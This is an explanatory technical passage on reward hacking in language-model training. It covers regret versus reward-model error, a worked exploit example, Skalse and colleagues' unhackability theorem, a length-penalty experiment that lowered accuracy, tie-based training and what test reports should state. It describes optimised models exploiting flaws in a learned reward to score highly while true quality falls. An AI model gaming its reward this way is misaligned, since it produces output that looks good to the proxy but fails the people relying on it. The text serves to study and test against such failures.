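A developer might hope to avoid searching by making the reward model's average error very small. What matters after training, however, is regret, the true quality lost by optimising the learned score instead of the true objective. Wen and colleagues define it for a limited amount of optimisation:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}.$$

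Here $J(\pi)$ is the average true quality of the trained model's answers, and $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest averages that any model could reach within the same KL limit. A regret of 0 is the best possible and 1 is the worst.

A small example shows how error and regret can diverge. One prompt has three possible answers, and the starting model produces each as often as it appears in the reward model's training data.

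| Answer | Share of training data | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 0.100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The average error is 0.001, but a model that maximises the learned score always gives the exploit, so its quality is 0 and its regret is 1. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the average error would fall to one in a million, but a model trained hard enough would still have a regret of 1.

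According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), Fluri and others showed in 2025 that a bound on a reward model's expected error can't in general guarantee low regret. A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem when the optimised model concentrates on responses that the starting model rarely writes. These results don't mean that every reward model with a low error will train a bad model.

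How much a clean result shows also depends on how far optimisation moves away from the data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the gap between average learned reward and average true reward using the training error and a coefficient that grows with this distance. The bound assumes that every response the trained model can write had some chance of appearing in the reward model's training data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a similar coverage factor in its bound on regret, and notes that this factor can be arbitrarily large even when the scores are bounded. Its method therefore chooses which responses to label to try to keep the factor small.

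For best-of-n, the factor is at most $n$, because selecting the best of $n$ responses can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely. If the average error is 0.001 on the starting model's own responses, it is at most 0.016 on the responses that best-of-16 selects. In the example, best-of-16 raises average quality from 0.54 to 0.81. With 5,000 samples, the bound is too loose to be useful, and average quality falls below 0.01.

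### Why almost no proxy is safe for every policy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how anyone optimises it. They describe behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the actions are the possible next tokens. A proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if they rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. A tie under either reward doesn't count.

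In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because any difference in proxy score is then at least 1 point, which the kitchen's 1 point can't outweigh.

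Random choices remove that protection. Suppose the robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, which is worth 0.5 under both rewards. If it instead cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, it gets 1.4 under the true reward but 0.4 under the proxy, which counts only the attic and bedroom, so the worse policy has the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a policy and every sufficiently small change to its probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem still applies when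 only policies with nearly the best proxy score are considered, since these also contain an open set.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. Their theorem doesn't quite prove this for a large language model, because it requires the policies the model can learn to contain an open set. They don't, since even billions of parameters are far too few to produce every possible combination of probabilities over long texts. But the conclusion also follows from a simpler argument. If a reward model ranks one pair of answers wrongly, and a language model can learn to give either answer while behaving the same otherwise, the two resulting versions of the language model are a hackable pair.

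Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or matching the true ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies must differ from one another in more than one direction. The theorem doesn't show that a developer's own reward model is one of these proxies, but a short list is practical to check. Ten saved versions of a language model, for example, form only 45 pairs for people to compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for a list of just two policies, the starting policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This guarantees that optimising the repaired reward doesn't make the policy worse than it was at the start.

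*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of unhackability clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. The definition counts a good behaviour that the proxy underrates as a failure, even though optimisation is unlikely to find that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. A tester should measure how often a particular kind of optimisation fails, since a guarantee for every policy is almost never available.

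### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Once a search has found a fault, developers can retrain the reward model on the bad answers, as in Adv-RM, or redesign an image metric so that only the reference gets the best score. A simpler repair is to subtract a penalty for one known bias. Lamparth and colleagues tested how such a penalty affects the rest of a language model's behaviour.

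They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO, the method that compares a group of responses to each prompt. The score came from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

The experiment included four training runs at each value of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and 8). When $\lambda$ is 8, a response 50 tokens longer than another must score 4 points higher on the reward model to get the same total reward.

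| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

A developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the repair a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-ended accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

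Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for a shift in optimisation pressure from the penalised feature to another one. Their explanation is plausible, because hedging takes words and reward models often score confident answers higher. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and the experiment doesn't show that this rise caused the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may have left out useful reasoning. The repair was harmful in either case, though the result comes from one small language model and one reward model.

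#### Why a fixed test set can miss the damage

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that test scores on a fixed set of responses can be identical whether a repair succeeds or fails. Their proof uses an artificial reward model that adds up three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and true quality. The repair removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the test data but may be correlated in the starting model's responses. In the table, the KL penalty has strength 1.

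| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the repair and the test data are the same in all four cases. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length indirectly rewarded quality, and removing that reward makes the trained model worse. Even if we knew the true quality of every response in the test set, we couldn't detect this from it, because it doesn't contain the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's answers. The label "bias substitution" is rather broad here, since it covers any change in confidence, including a fall.

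The proof depends on the test data differing from the starting model's responses. If the tester uses the starting model's responses and knows the strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty, they can estimate what training would produce by weighting each response by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training would favour responses that are rare in the sample, which is also when exploits are most likely to matter.

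They found a similar problem when they re-tested a published method for removing length bias from existing reward models. Across five models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. These figures pool responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models favoured shorter responses after the repair, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. In one mathematics test, best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

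#### Testing the repaired reward model

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n or a short training run with the repaired reward model on at least two starting models ("reference policies") from different families. The tester should compare the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the results with those from the unrepaired reward model. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show that the repair had removed one bias without introducing another. Twelve reported that the trained models improved, but did not report the full set of side effects. Even a complete test covers only the biases that someone thought to measure.

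A repair can also change the scale of the scores. Halving every difference between scores has the same effect on the optimum as doubling the KL penalty. The trained model then stays closer to the reference model, and may look safer only because it was optimized less strongly. Accuracy on pairs stays the same because the ranking is unchanged, so it can't be used to detect this. Comparing the models trained before and after the repair at the same KL divergence is fairer.

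After a repair, developers should rerun the old search with the same budget but on new prompts, since the repair may have fixed only the examples it used. Earlier failures are still useful for checking that a known fault hasn't returned. Repeated testing can also produce a clean result by chance. If the repairs achieve nothing and the failure rate stays at 3%, each test on 100 new prompts has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, so a developer who repairs and tests ten times has about a 39% chance of getting at least one clean result. A final test on a larger set of prompts, chosen in advance and used once, avoids most of this problem.

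### Training on equally good answers

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) try to reduce reliance on irrelevant features by adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in an irrelevant feature, such as the number of emojis, with the winner chosen at random. If the model's implied scores for the two responses differ by $m$, training on the tie pushes the difference towards zero, with a strength proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. For the same change in features, the push is nearly eight times as strong at $m = 2$ as at $m = 0.2$, and it is zero at $m = 0$.

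Choosing the ties with the largest gaps therefore makes sense. This rule takes less computation than their other selection rule, which estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features, and it worked about as well or better in their experiments.

They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, tended to favour the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. With 500 selected ties, the model chose correctly 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a similar test with emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

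Moya and colleagues knew which features were irrelevant and could change them without affecting quality. They leave open how to build reliable ties for ordinary preference data. A search could help by finding the features that bad winners share, but someone would still have to decide which are irrelevant. The language-model tests measured accuracy on fixed pairs, so they don't show whether further optimisation would exploit some other feature.

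### What a test report must state

Readers can interpret a clean result only if they know how thoroughly the tester searched for spurious optima. Details of the search also let others repeat the test after a repair.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| References | The reference answers, who accepted them, and how other good answers to the same prompts score |
| Search and budget | The method and settings, the number of responses scored per prompt, the KL divergence reached and the stopping rule |
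| Starting points | The texts, images or models from which the search began, and the number of restarts |
| Prompts | Their source and number, how the tester chose them, and whether any of them helped to build the repair |
| Judge | Who or what judged the answers, what they could see, and how often they were right on pairs with known answers |
| Controls | Results for ordinary responses, random text and a planted fault |
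| Failures | Each bad answer in full, with its prompt, its reference answer and both scores |

Once the report includes these details, it can state the main result briefly: "Best-of-64 found no bad answer that outscored its reference on 100 randomly chosen customer-service prompts, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3%." The report should also list earlier rounds of testing and searches that found nothing, because a reader who sees only the last clean round can't tell how many rounds came before it.

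If there are too many failures to print, it is enough to print the highest-scoring ones, a random sample, and a count of repeated texts. Readers can then check whether the judge was right to call an answer bad. They may also notice a pattern that the tester missed, since some patterns, like the one in BLEURT's hotel reviews, are obvious after reading a few examples.
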